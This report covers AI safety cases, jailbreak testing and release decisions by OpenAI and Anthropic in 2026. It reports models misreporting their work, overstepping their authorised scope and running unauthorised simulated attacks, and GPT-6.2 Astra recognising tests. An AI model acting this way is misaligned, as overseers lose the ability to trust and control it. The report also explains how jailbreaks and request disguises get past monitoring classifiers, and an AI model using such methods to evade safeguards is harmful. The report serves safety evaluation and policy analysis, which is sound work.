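A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers have long written them for nuclear plants and railways. The author starts with an overall claim, such as "criminals will not cause severe harm with this model's cyber skills", divides it into smaller claims, and gives evidence for each. Reviewers who disagree with the conclusion can then point to the claim they reject.

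Under Google DeepMind's framework, the release of a model that has reached a critical capability level depends on a safety case. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) announces that the company has introduced safety cases too. OpenAI now also requires a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use, and another before it is released to the public.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) contains a detailed argument of this type about models that might act against their developers. The argument has eight main claims, several with sub-claims. One is that the company's analysis of possible threats is sufficient. A separate section covers ways the argument could be wrong, such as models having stronger hidden abilities than Anthropic believes.

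For misuse, OpenAI's framework describes what a safety case would have to show. The lab lists every plausible known way in which a malicious user could cause severe harm with the model, and answers each with at least one of three claims:

- Robustness: users can't get the dangerous help, because the model refuses and withstands jailbreaks.
- Usage monitoring: the lab stops malicious users before they can do harm on an unacceptable scale.
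- Trust-based access: the people who can use the model won't misuse it in this way.

Since one claim can be enough, a model can fail a jailbreak test and still have sufficient safeguards. If a jailbreak makes the model write the file-transfer exploit, OpenAI can't rely on robustness for that request. But it could argue that its monitors would catch the user in time, or that it limits such work to security staff whose identity it has checked.

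The framework also suggests evidence for each claim. For robustness, the evidence includes red-teamers' success relative to the resources they used, results from bounties and benchmarks, and how often jailbreaks were found in earlier releases. For monitoring, it includes the share of harmful use that the monitors catch, the time OpenAI takes to block a newly discovered jailbreak, and whether red-teamers can open many accounts without being noticed. For access, OpenAI can release a model to gradually larger groups and watch for abuse.

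### A worked example

These measurements can be combined into a rough estimate of harm. All the numbers in this example are invented. A lab decides that jailbreaks of its cyber safeguards may cause at most $10 million of expected damage a year, counting only damage that attackers could not have done without the model. It makes five assumptions:

- 200 criminals a year make a serious attempt to jailbreak the model.
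- Finding a jailbreak takes a criminal 50 hours on average.
- The lab detects and bans an attacker after 5 hours on average.
- Once a jailbreak works, the lab needs 3 days on average to discover and block it.
- A criminal with a working jailbreak causes $100,000 of damage a day.

If the chance of success and the chance of a ban both stay the same from hour to hour, the chance that an attacker succeeds before the ban is

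(1/50) ÷ (1/50 + 1/5) = 1/11, or about 9%

About 18 of the 200 criminals therefore succeed. The expected damage is

attackers × chance of success × days until repair × damage per day

which comes to 200 × 1/11 × 3 × $100,000, or about $5.5 million. This is below the limit, so the safeguards pass. The table shows what happens when the lab changes one assumption and leaves the others as they are.

| Changed assumption | Criminals who succeed | Expected damage | Result |
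|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | $5.5 million | Pass |
| Finding a jailbreak takes 6 hours | 91 | $27 million | Fail |
| Blocking a jailbreak takes 14 days | 18 | $25 million | Fail |
| Each criminal can use ten accounts in turn | 123 | $37 million | Fail |
| The first to succeed shares the jailbreak with all the others | 200 | $60 million | Fail |

The six-hour figure is how long AISI's experts took to jailbreak GPT-5.5. The 50-hour figure in the first row is a cautious estimate from a 3,000-hour test that found nothing. A more generous estimate from the same test is 1,000 hours, in which case about one criminal would succeed and the expected damage would fall to $0.3 million.

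In the last three rows, the model is exactly as hard to jailbreak as in the first. With ten accounts, for example, the safety case fails because the lab can't keep banned users out. A resistance score would not show this problem, and to fix it, the lab would have to improve its identity checks.

Red-teamers can measure how long a jailbreak takes and how soon monitoring detects it, but no test can show how many criminals will try or how much damage they will do. If the damage could be anywhere from $10,000 to $1 million a day, the estimate in the first row ranges from about $0.5 million to $55 million, so the same jailbreak test results could justify either a pass or a failure.

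Rare disasters make the estimate even less certain. Suppose each of the 18 successful criminals also has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing $200 billion of damage, which OpenAI would class as severe harm. This adds about $36 million to the expected damage, although such a disaster would happen only about once in 5,500 years. Neither OpenAI's framework nor Anthropic's policy states how small the chance of a catastrophe must be.

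Someone outside the team that wrote a safety case is more likely to question its weakest assumption. Anthropic sends unredacted Risk Reports to at least 200 employees and aims to have people outside the company review them. It requires an external review only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one, or if a heavily redacted report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research.

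### What the law requires

New laws increasingly use these frameworks to hold companies to account, as Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note in their assessment of twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework that explains how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk, apply safeguards and judge whether those safeguards are adequate. They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. If they materially change their framework, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

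The state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million if a large developer breaks its own framework. This gives the labs' pass marks some legal force, but makes a precise pass mark riskier than a vague one, because a court could check whether a model answered more than 1 in 20 restricted queries much more easily than whether safeguards had failed to "sufficiently minimize" a risk.

California's definition of catastrophic risk starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. OpenAI's threshold for severe harm is far higher. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for the Californian and European rules. OpenAI (2026) describes the *Preparedness Framework* as the foundation of its approach and the new document as an application of the relevant parts to specific legal duties. Anthropic also keeps its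 compliance with such legal definitions in separate documents, so the framework that a regulator would enforce is not always a lab's best-known one.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but signing it gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Meta declined to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Under that chapter, a company must define which levels of risk it accepts and justify its choice. Before releasing a model, it must decide whether the model stays within those levels with a margin for error. Its safeguards must be sufficiently robust against attacks such as jailbreaks. If the risk is unacceptable, the company must take measures such as restricting or withholding the model.

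METR (2025) has written a template framework based mainly on this chapter. It has separate headings for the decision to accept a risk, the effectiveness of safeguards, and models that are "similarly safe or safer" than existing ones. In Europe too, a company can therefore use a comparison with an earlier model. It gives its reasoning to the EU's AI Office, which receives the company's framework and a report on each model. The public may see only summaries, which the Code calls for only where they help to assess or reduce the risks.

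New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, largely follows California's approach and also requires large developers to publish a framework.

None of the three sets a pass mark for jailbreak tests. The EU's Code comes closest because it calls for robustness against jailbreaks and a reasoned limit on risk, but companies choose the attacks, the cut-off and the limit themselves.

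## Release decisions taken after jailbreak tests

Companies set their own pass marks for jailbreak tests, so their releases are the best evidence of what they accept in practice. A lab whose model does badly can patch the safeguards and release the model, release it with narrower access, delay it or cancel it. OpenAI did all four between April and November 2026, although jailbreak tests were not always the reason.

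### GPT-5.5: a patch that AISI could not check

AISI tested the cyber skills and safeguards of GPT-5.5 in spring 2026. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the model solved 71.4% of AISI's hardest isolated security tasks, versus 52.4% for GPT-5.4. In 2 of 10 attempts, it also completed a simulated attack on a company network that AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. Nobody was defending the network, but these skills would still give a criminal good reason to want the model without its safeguards.

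The universal jailbreak that AISI's experts developed in six hours also worked on multi-step agentic tasks. OpenAI then updated its safety system, but AISI could not verify the final safeguards because of a configuration problem in the deployed version. GPT-5.5 was already available in ChatGPT and through OpenAI's API when The Decoder reported these findings.

OpenAI released the model to the public without waiting for AISI to confirm that the patch worked. The patch may have blocked a whole class of attacks, in which case the same experts might have needed days to find another jailbreak. If it blocked only the one AISI had reported, they could probably have found another at least as quickly as the first, since they now knew the system. AISI's results don't show which it did.

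Anthropic, by contrast, gave only a small group access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with similar abilities to GPT-5.5. It solved 68.6% of the same expert tasks, within the margin of error of GPT-5.5's result, and completed the network attack in 3 of 10 attempts. The Decoder suggests that AISI's results on GPT-5.5 mean Anthropic could have skipped this precaution, or that the real reason for it was a shortage of computing power. The comparison could equally support the conclusion that OpenAI should have restricted GPT-5.5, since experts could break its safeguards in six hours.

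### GPT-5.6: release with more jailbreaks expected

AISI tested GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released in July 2026, in rounds. AISI reported the jailbreaks it found, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, and AISI attacked again. According to OpenAI's system card, AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, and these appeared not to lower the model's scores on public hacking tests. An attacker with one would therefore have had something close to an unguarded GPT-5.6.

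OpenAI doesn't say how many rounds of testing there were or how long AISI needed in each, so readers can't tell whether the jailbreaks became harder to find. OpenAI worked to block the reported jailbreaks before launch, but it doesn't describe a final round in which AISI tried and failed to jailbreak the repaired system. AISI expected more testing to find similar jailbreaks.

OpenAI nevertheless made the model broadly available, partly because its abilities were limited. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol could find flaws and produce pieces of exploits, but it could not carry out a full attack on a well-defended target on its own. OpenAI had planned its cyber safeguards around three disasters: an intrusion into industrial control systems, a flaw in widely used software that lets an attack spread by itself, and a multi-billion-dollar intrusion into international banks. A lack of skill, money and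 equipment currently holds back criminals who attempt any of these, and OpenAI thought GPT-5.6 would not necessarily remove those obstacles, especially against well-defended targets.

This argument is weaker for ordinary crime. A thief with the file-transfer exploit doesn't need to break into a bank if many of the companies running the program are poorly defended. OpenAI acknowledges that GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 are significantly better than earlier models at attacking such targets, possibly on a large scale, and lists preventing these attacks as a second aim of its safeguards.

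The company also argues that serious help with a cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model. If each exchange needs its own jailbreak, the model performs worse and the effort required of the attacker "increases exponentially". Whether effort grows that fast depends on whether the attacker has to start again after a refusal. If an attack takes 30 exchanges and each jailbreak attempt works half the time, an attacker who has to start again has about a one in a billion chance of getting through all 30 exchanges on each try. An attacker who can retry only the refused step needs about 60 attempts on average, so the effort grows in proportion to the length of the attack. Account bans make retrying riskier, so the real effort is somewhere between the two. But some of AISI's jailbreaks avoided this problem because one technique kept working through a whole task.

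The next layer is monitoring. A fast classifier picks out conversations about dangerous subjects and passes them to a second model, which blocks replies that break OpenAI's rules. On a set of difficult cases, the combined system caught 94.8% of the biological ones and 80.6% of the cyber ones. A technique that gets one dangerous exchange past the monitors will probably get the next one past them too, so they protect much less against a universal jailbreak than they would if each miss were independent. With independent misses at the 19.4% cyber rate, an attack with ten dangerous exchanges would escape notice about once in 13 million attempts. OpenAI can also review, restrict or ban accounts that repeatedly try to build exploits, even if the monitors miss some of their requests.

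OpenAI also considered the benefits of a broad release. GPT-5.6 seemed better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them, so defenders stood to gain more than attackers. The company warned that the defenders' advantage may shrink as models improve at attacking. Less than two months later, it placed Astra at the Critical level because Astra could both find unknown flaws and exploit them.

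These arguments don't depend on the safeguards withstanding AISI's experts, and OpenAI's public summary of the arguments gives no minimum time the safeguards had to hold. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group based its recommendation on a longer internal report, which might include one.

OpenAI also accepted slightly weaker refusals in biology in exchange for a more useful model. Tested without monitors, GPT-5.6 Sol replied safely to 94.3% of severe biological prompts, down from 95.8% for GPT-5.5. It answered 98.9% of harmless biology requests, up from 91.7%. Unsafe replies to the severe prompts became about a third more common, while unnecessary refusals fell by almost nine tenths. The monitors might stop many of the additional unsafe replies.

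FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in GPT-5.6 Sol, but this result came too late to influence the release. It doesn't contradict AISI's prediction, because FAR.AI combined known attacks and the prediction was about experts who develop new ones.

### GPT-6 Astra: a delay and two kinds of restriction

OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra because of its capabilities. In August 2026, when it could not rule out the Critical level, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet new security requirements. These included isolated test environments, limits on network access and stronger protection for the model's weights. They were meant to prevent theft of the model and stop it from reaching outside systems, which are separate problems from jailbreaks by users. Jailbreak testing continued during the delay, but OpenAI did not attribute the delay to a jailbreak result.

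The safeguards OpenAI released included protections against new jailbreaks it had found in testing, although blocking known attacks doesn't necessarily make a model much harder to break in general.

A separate test with adaptive attackers is better evidence of general improvement. OpenAI reports that Astra did better than earlier models against these attackers, which were quite different from the ones used in training. The company ran the test without classifiers or other production safeguards, so the improvement comes from the model's own refusals.

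OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September. The first users were a limited group in Daybreak, a programme that gives vetted organisations specialised AI tools for security work, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*. Paying ChatGPT subscribers had expected access too, and many complained. Within hours, Altman apologised for the "messy rollout" and promised to get Astra to everyone as quickly as possible.

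OpenAI planned a short limit on who could use Astra and a longer one on what most users could do with it. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* points out that the Critical rating doesn't mean any user can get the model to attack well-defended systems just by asking. An ordinary subscriber who sends the file-transfer request should therefore get a refusal even after the general release.

The consultant who tests the program for its owner could apply to Daybreak instead. OpenAI recommends that most defenders use the level of access that covers finding flaws, reviewing code and checking patches. Another level, Daybreak Red, is for authorised work such as checking whether an exploit works. It includes GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI trained to do better at specialised security tasks and to refuse fewer risky requests.

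Someone with this access has much less need for a jailbreak, so a high refusal rate for the public model doesn't show that Daybreak Red is safe. If a criminal obtains an approved account, OpenAI has to rely on monitoring and the remaining restrictions on the most dangerous requests.

There is less independent evidence about Astra's resistance to jailbreaks than about GPT-5.5's. AISI's blog lists no post up to 26 October 2026 whose title or summary announces a jailbreak test of a model newer than GPT-5.5. A post may include such a test without announcing it, since AISI presented its GPT-5.5 evaluation as one of cyber capabilities. AISI may also have given OpenAI results that it did not publish. Its findings on GPT-5.6 became known through OpenAI's system card.

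AISI published a warning about Astra on 28 September, after the release had begun. In simulations, the model carried out unauthorised attacks through the software supply chain without being asked, and did so more often than earlier OpenAI models. A jailbreak test would not detect this problem, which could occur even in a system that refuses every malicious user.

### GPT-6.1 Astra: cancelled for a different reason

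On the same day, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, who leads OpenAI's safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for how it reported its work to users, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.

Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* reports that GPT-6.1 Astra wasn't always honest about what it had or hadn't done. The model also went ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools and services when that might be unsafe. It did worse than its predecessor in both areas, although it was better at finishing difficult tasks without help.

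Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its scope and preventing "laziness", its tendency to give up at obstacles. A model could exceed its scope even when the user asks for nothing forbidden. For example, when asked to fix a bug in a file-transfer program, it might change settings on a live server because that was the quickest way to finish. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra over behaviour of this kind, and neither Jain nor the press reports mention a jailbreak.

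Mint calls the decision a rare case of a major developer abandoning a release because of safety concerns. GPT-6.2 Astra came out seven weeks later, so for the product line as a whole, the cancellation worked much like a delay. In November OpenAI described GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model it holds back when it needs "more time to meet our safety standards".

### GPT-6.2 Astra: release after a decline in resistance

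OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* on 17 November 2026. Early tests had shown that GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol resisted jailbreaks less well than GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI responded by making the two newer models refuse a wider range of high-risk requests. thezvi praised the company for reporting the decline plainly but considered the problem only partly corrected.

Refusing more kinds of requests doesn't necessarily make each refusal harder to defeat. Suppose the model used to help find the flaw in the file-transfer program but refused to write the exploit. If it now refuses both, an attacker needs a jailbreak for both steps, which makes the attack slower and easier to notice. But a universal jailbreak may defeat the new refusal as easily as the old one, and the consultant loses help that she used to get without a jailbreak. To measure the effect of the change, OpenAI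 would have to compare how long skilled attackers need before and after it.

At launch, OpenAI also planned to limit the version of GPT-6.2 Astra with fewer cyber refusals to a smaller group that it had approved separately for Daybreak Red. Approval covers one subject and one use, and monitoring continues. OpenAI later said that the version AISI tested on its Zero Energy network predated the restrictions introduced at launch, according to РБК-Украина's *GPT-6 Astra прошла самый сложный кибертест британского правительства*.

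AISI published the Zero Energy results two weeks after the release. They show what could happen if the new restrictions fail. Qubit's *Öt óra kellett az OpenAI modelljének* (2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre thinks the simulated network was probably better protected than many real ones. The Centre also thinks the latest models could break into some British companies without human help.

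The system card also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being tested. thezvi suspects that this affected some of the capability results. Recognising tests could also make a model seem more resistant to jailbreaks than it is, because it might refuse more often in a test than it would with a real user.

OpenAI has not explained why it released GPT-6.2 Astra after a decline in jailbreak resistance but cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra after a decline in alignment. One plausible reason is that other safeguards can compensate for weak refusals. Classifiers can block dangerous replies, and identity checks can keep criminals from using the most capable version. Neither helps much when the model oversteps its instructions while doing permitted work for an honest user.

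A decline in alignment doesn't automatically stop a release. GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports to users. That resembles one of the faults for which OpenAI rejected GPT-6.1 Astra. The difference may have been one of degree, but OpenAI doesn't say in its statements about the two models how much of this behaviour is acceptable.

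### What outside results show about other labs

Anthropic has also limited access. It offers Mythos 5 to trusted partners and Fable 5 to the public, a split similar to the one between Daybreak Red and the public Astra. A small group of known customers is easier to monitor, but restricting one version protects the public only if the safeguards on the public version hold.

FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in both Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 after their release. Tests of released models can reveal weak safeguards, but not how Google and xAI made their release decisions. Each company may have seen similar results before release and accepted the risk, or it may never have run a comparable test. A stricter pass mark would have helped in the first case, while the second would have required more thorough testing.

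Claude Fable 5.1 did worse than Fable 5 when Franco tested persuasive rewording. A lab might knowingly accept such a decline because the new model is safer in another area, or discover it only when an outsider publishes the result. To know which happened, readers need the lab's pre-release test results and its reasons for releasing the model.

### Has a jailbreak result ever stopped a release?

The table sorts OpenAI's decisions by outcome. GPT-6 Astra appears twice because OpenAI first delayed it and then restricted it.

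| Outcome | Model | Role of the jailbreak tests |
|---|---|---|
| Release after a patch | GPT-5.5 | AISI found a universal jailbreak; OpenAI updated the safeguards, but AISI could not verify the final version |
| Release after a patch | GPT-5.6 | AISI found universal jailbreaks in every round; OpenAI worked to block the reported ones |
| Delay | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI tested for jailbreaks during the delay, but attributed it to the model's cyber capability |
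| Release with narrower access | GPT-6 Astra | New jailbreaks led to added protections; the Critical rating was the main reason for restricting access |
| Release with narrower access | GPT-6.2 Astra | A decline in resistance led to stricter refusals |
| Cancellation | GPT-6.1 Astra | None reported; the model failed on alignment |

OpenAI did not publicly withhold a model because of a jailbreak result in any of these cases. Among the models discussed here, Claude Fable 5 comes closest to being withheld for that reason. Anthropic took it offline after reports of a jailbreak, but the model had already been released and the US government had just restricted its use.

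Universal jailbreaks probably exist for every model, so a lab that refused to release any model with one could release almost nothing. Labs therefore have to decide how much effort an attacker should need and assess how much harm could follow. AISI jailbroke GPT-5.5 in six hours and GPT-5.6 often in only hours, and OpenAI released both. If OpenAI requires a minimum amount of expert effort, that minimum must be below these times or depend heavily on the other safeguards.

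Labs can also respond to jailbreaks relatively easily late in development. They can block a reported technique, make the model refuse more, or limit its riskiest functions to vetted users. Any of these can be quicker than retraining a model that misleads its users. A lab that learns of a jailbreak a week before launch is therefore more likely to change the safeguards than the launch date, especially if it doesn't wait for outsiders to test the fix.

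Public records probably understate how often jailbreak tests delay a model's release. A lab doesn't have to announce a launch date in advance or explain why it missed an internal one. If it spends an extra month fixing its safeguards, outsiders may see only a later release and a better score in the system card.

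## The withdrawal and return of Claude Fable 5

A reported jailbreak led to the shutdown of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, three days after its public release. Anthropic had tested the model's safeguards for thousands of hours with outside help and published many of the results, but this work did not settle how serious the jailbreak was.

### What Anthropic claimed at launch

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, which is far better at hacking than Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 wrote a working exploit in 88.4% of attempts on known flaws in Firefox, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8. When Fable 5's classifiers flag a request, it goes to Opus 4.8 instead, so Anthropic concluded that the public would get roughly Opus 4.8's cyber skills as long as the classifiers worked.

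The classifiers work in two stages. A probe reads the model's internal signals in every conversation and passes anything suspicious to a second AI model, which helps decide whether to block it. On ExploitBench, where the task is openly to build an exploit, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs, after an average of 27 turns.

Anthropic also tested the safeguards against attackers. One automated attacker had 400 turns to complete a short hacking task and could rewind the conversation whenever the model blocked it. SC Media reports that the attacker succeeded in 5.4% of attempts on Fable 5 and 56.6% on Opus 4.8. A bug bounty drew about 100,000 attempts over an estimated 1,000 hours and produced two jailbreaks that worked on specific tasks, but no universal jailbreak.

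Anthropic disclosed in its launch post that AISI had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first round of testing. The company defined a universal jailbreak as one that lets a user interact with the model as if it had no safeguards. AISI's findings presumably fell short of this definition, because Anthropic still maintained on 12 June that no tester had found a universal jailbreak.

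The system card concludes that breaking the cyber safeguards is "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". Dianne Na Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, told Fortune (2026) that the company was releasing the model because it felt more confident in the safeguards. The company had also accepted more false alarms. Anthropic (2026) explains that it prioritized the classifiers' robustness and coverage "in order to launch Fable more quickly" and planned to make the classifiers more precise later.

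### The shutdown

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives the time and terms of the order. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it. Most accounts of the hours before the order come from unnamed people quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*.

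| Date (2026, US Eastern time) | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners | Anthropic |
| 11 June, evening | Amazon tells officials that it has jailbroken the model; at least five other companies also call that evening or the next morning | Unnamed sources in Axios |
| 12 June, early | Officials spend hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model | An unnamed official in Axios |
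| 12 June, 1 p.m. | The government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down | An unnamed Anthropic source in Axios |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the export control order | Anthropic; an official confirmed the letter to Bloomberg |
| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Users lose access to Fable 5 | Axios |
| 26 June | The government lets some US organisations use Mythos 5 again | Anthropic |
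| 30 June | The government lifts the controls on Fable 5 | Anthropic |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide | Anthropic |

The ban on foreign nationals applied even to Anthropic's employees. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

A ban on foreigners is an odd response to a jailbreak, because an American criminal could use the jailbreak just as well. The order also covered Mythos 5, whose users did not need to bypass the cyber safeguards because these had already been lifted for them. An administration official told Axios that the government did not see other models as national security threats because they fell short of the bar Mythos had set. This suggests officials were reacting to the underlying model's capability at least as much as to the jailbreak.

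Anthropic later confirmed that researchers at Amazon, a major investor in the company, had found the bypass. Tech Times' *Amazon Triggered Claude Fable 5 Shutdown* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, personally alerted the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Amazon replied only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it doesn't discuss those conversations.

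The two sides also disagree about whether Anthropic refused to act. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, gave the administration's version under his own name on 13 June. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he wrote that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had declined. Sacks said he believed this after talking to people inside and outside government, so his account is also second-hand.

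Anthropic's unnamed source told Axios that the company received a deadline but no details of the threat. Both versions could be true. Officials might say a company refused if it kept its model online past the deadline, while the company might feel that nobody had told it what to fix.

The White House may have had another motive. Semafor, as cited by Tom's Hardware, reported that it acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, but the report relied on one unnamed person. That suspicion would make the ban on foreign nationals easier to understand. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the White House had not raised Chinese access in its conversations about the jailbreak.

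### How serious the bypass was

In its first statement, Anthropic described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws, and mentioned a small number of minor, already known vulnerabilities. On 30 June, Anthropic added that in one case Fable 5 had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw.

Anthropic then gave the same work to other models. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had given access only to routine defensive work and had not exposed any ability unique to Mythos.

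Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, supported this view after Anthropic showed her Amazon's report. She told Axios that the researchers had asked questions any defender would ask and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the findings.

She was also among more than 100 security experts and technology executives who signed an open letter asking for the controls to be lifted. According to The Decoder, they argued that Anthropic's models are not uniquely good at finding flaws, and that the controls deprived defenders of the best tools while Chinese open-weight models were only months behind. Anthropic's own tests support the claim that its models are not unique more strongly for finding flaws than for exploiting them. On CyberGym, where models reproduce known flaws from a description, Mythos 5 scored 83.8% and Opus 4.8 scored 78.1%, but Mythos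 5 succeeded ten times as often as Opus 4.8 on the Firefox exploits.

Sacks based his argument on that greater capability. He argued that only the safeguards separated a consumer product from a cyberweapon, so a way around them was hard to call anything but serious. An unnamed source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been "overly confident" and should have fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing it as isolated.

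Anthropic judged the bypass by what Amazon had obtained with it, while Sacks considered what someone might obtain. Anthropic's comparison is good evidence about the outputs in the report. But if the flaws in the codebase were easy enough for any competent model to find, the comparison would give the same result whether the bypass unlocked a little of Mythos 5's ability or all of it.

A more informative test would use the technique on tasks that Mythos 5 can do and Opus 4.8 can't, such as most of the Firefox exploits. If Fable 5 succeeded only about 9% of the time, the bypass would add nothing to what the public already had. A rate near 88% would justify much of the government's alarm. Anthropic's public account doesn't describe such a test, and the government gave no specific details of its concern in its letter.

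### Four categories and a safety margin

After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a detailed list of what the model's cyber classifiers should block.

| Category | Examples | What Anthropic intends |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware and other malware, sabotage of power or water systems, removal of stolen data | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (authorised break-ins to test security), writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find | Block until Anthropic can better limit access to known good actors |
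| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign use | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs, fixing simple or known flaws | Allow, apart from false alarms |

The vulnerabilities in Amazon's report belong in the low-risk category if, as Anthropic says, other models could find them. The exploit demonstration is harder to classify because Anthropic lists all exploit development as high-risk, with no exception for what other models can do. "Routine defensive work" therefore describes most of the outputs better than it describes the exploit demonstration.

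The blocked part of the low-risk category falls within Anthropic's safety margin. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a classifier scores each request's risk from 0 to 100, and disguising a request lowers its score by 25 points. The file-transfer request scores 70 when worded plainly and 45 in disguise. If the classifier blocks everything above 50, the disguised request gets through, but if the lab widens the margin by blocking everything above 20, the classifier blocks it.

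With the wider margin, the classifier now also blocks every harmless request that scores between 20 and 50. The wider margin also creates minor jailbreaks. A request to look for simple bugs might score 30 and be blocked, but the same disguise would lower its score to 5 and let it through.

Anthropic classified every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by 30 June as minor. It also counts a bypass as minor if the bypass sometimes works on ambiguous requests just beyond the margin, and it may have classified the exploit demonstration on that basis. In Anthropic's view, even a narrow jailbreak that unlocks something clearly dangerous is usually only low to moderate in severity.

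When officials were deciding what to do on 12 June, they knew that Anthropic had promised strong safeguards and that Amazon had bypassed them, but they did not have the detailed list. A company with such a wide margin must be able to explain quickly which bypasses matter.

### The fix and the return

Anthropic worked with the government to train the new classifier, which the company says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. In the remaining cases, the model may give information too vague to help an attacker.

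CAISI researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic's account is accurate, experts at the Commerce Department thought highly of the old safeguards, whose failure had prompted the department's order.

The new classifier's extra false alarms in effect widened the safety margin further. But users had already complained about excessive blocking before the shutdown, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*.

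It is less clear how much the fix hinders attackers. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which Anthropic says could find the same flaws and write the same demonstration, so an attacker who wanted only what Amazon obtained would lose little. The classifier adds real protection if the technique would also have worked on harder targets, a possibility Anthropic had played down.

The government seems to have settled for less than it first demanded. During the suspension, officials told WIRED that Anthropic would have to make the safeguards impossible to bypass, which security experts called unachievable, according to The Executive Brief's *White House tells Anthropic to block jailbreaks for Fable 5 release*. Fable 5 returned even though Anthropic still said that probably no model can be fully robust.

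Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in a letter to Anthropic that the company had agreed to "proactively detect and address security risks". ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* also quotes his later statement that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. The June executive order had not created a power to approve models, but after the ban Anthropic needed the government's consent to offer Fable 5 again.

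Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and to provide staff to help test them. It also promised to notify officials quickly of significant jailbreaks and to share the safeguards it builds in response. Outsiders can report cyber jailbreaks through its new programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws. A new team monitors the main reporting channels around the clock.

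### No agreed measure of severity

Amazon's finding didn't contradict the published results of the launch tests. Anthropic had warned that some jailbreaks would work, and its own bounty had already turned up two narrow ones. But the results were little help in deciding how to respond, because officials needed to know how much harm one particular technique could do, and the tests had measured how hard it was to break the safeguards broadly.

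There was no accepted scale for judging how severe the jailbreak was. Anthropic argued that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly all new releases across the industry. That is a good argument against withdrawing a model over every jailbreak, but it doesn't show that this one was harmless. The government could point to the power of the underlying model, but it published no criteria for when a jailbreak justifies a patch, restricted access or a shutdown. Neither side could show that its response was proportionate. On 26 June, while the model was still offline, CNAS wrote that the jailbreak's severity remained contested. Anthropic and its partners began drafting a common severity scale.

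By September, Anthropic had loosened its restrictions by letting Fable 5.1 look for vulnerabilities in source code. It designed the model's safeguards to block the same risky dual-use requests as before, but users could now openly ask for much of what Amazon's researchers had needed a jailbreak to get.

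## Scales for rating the severity of a jailbreak

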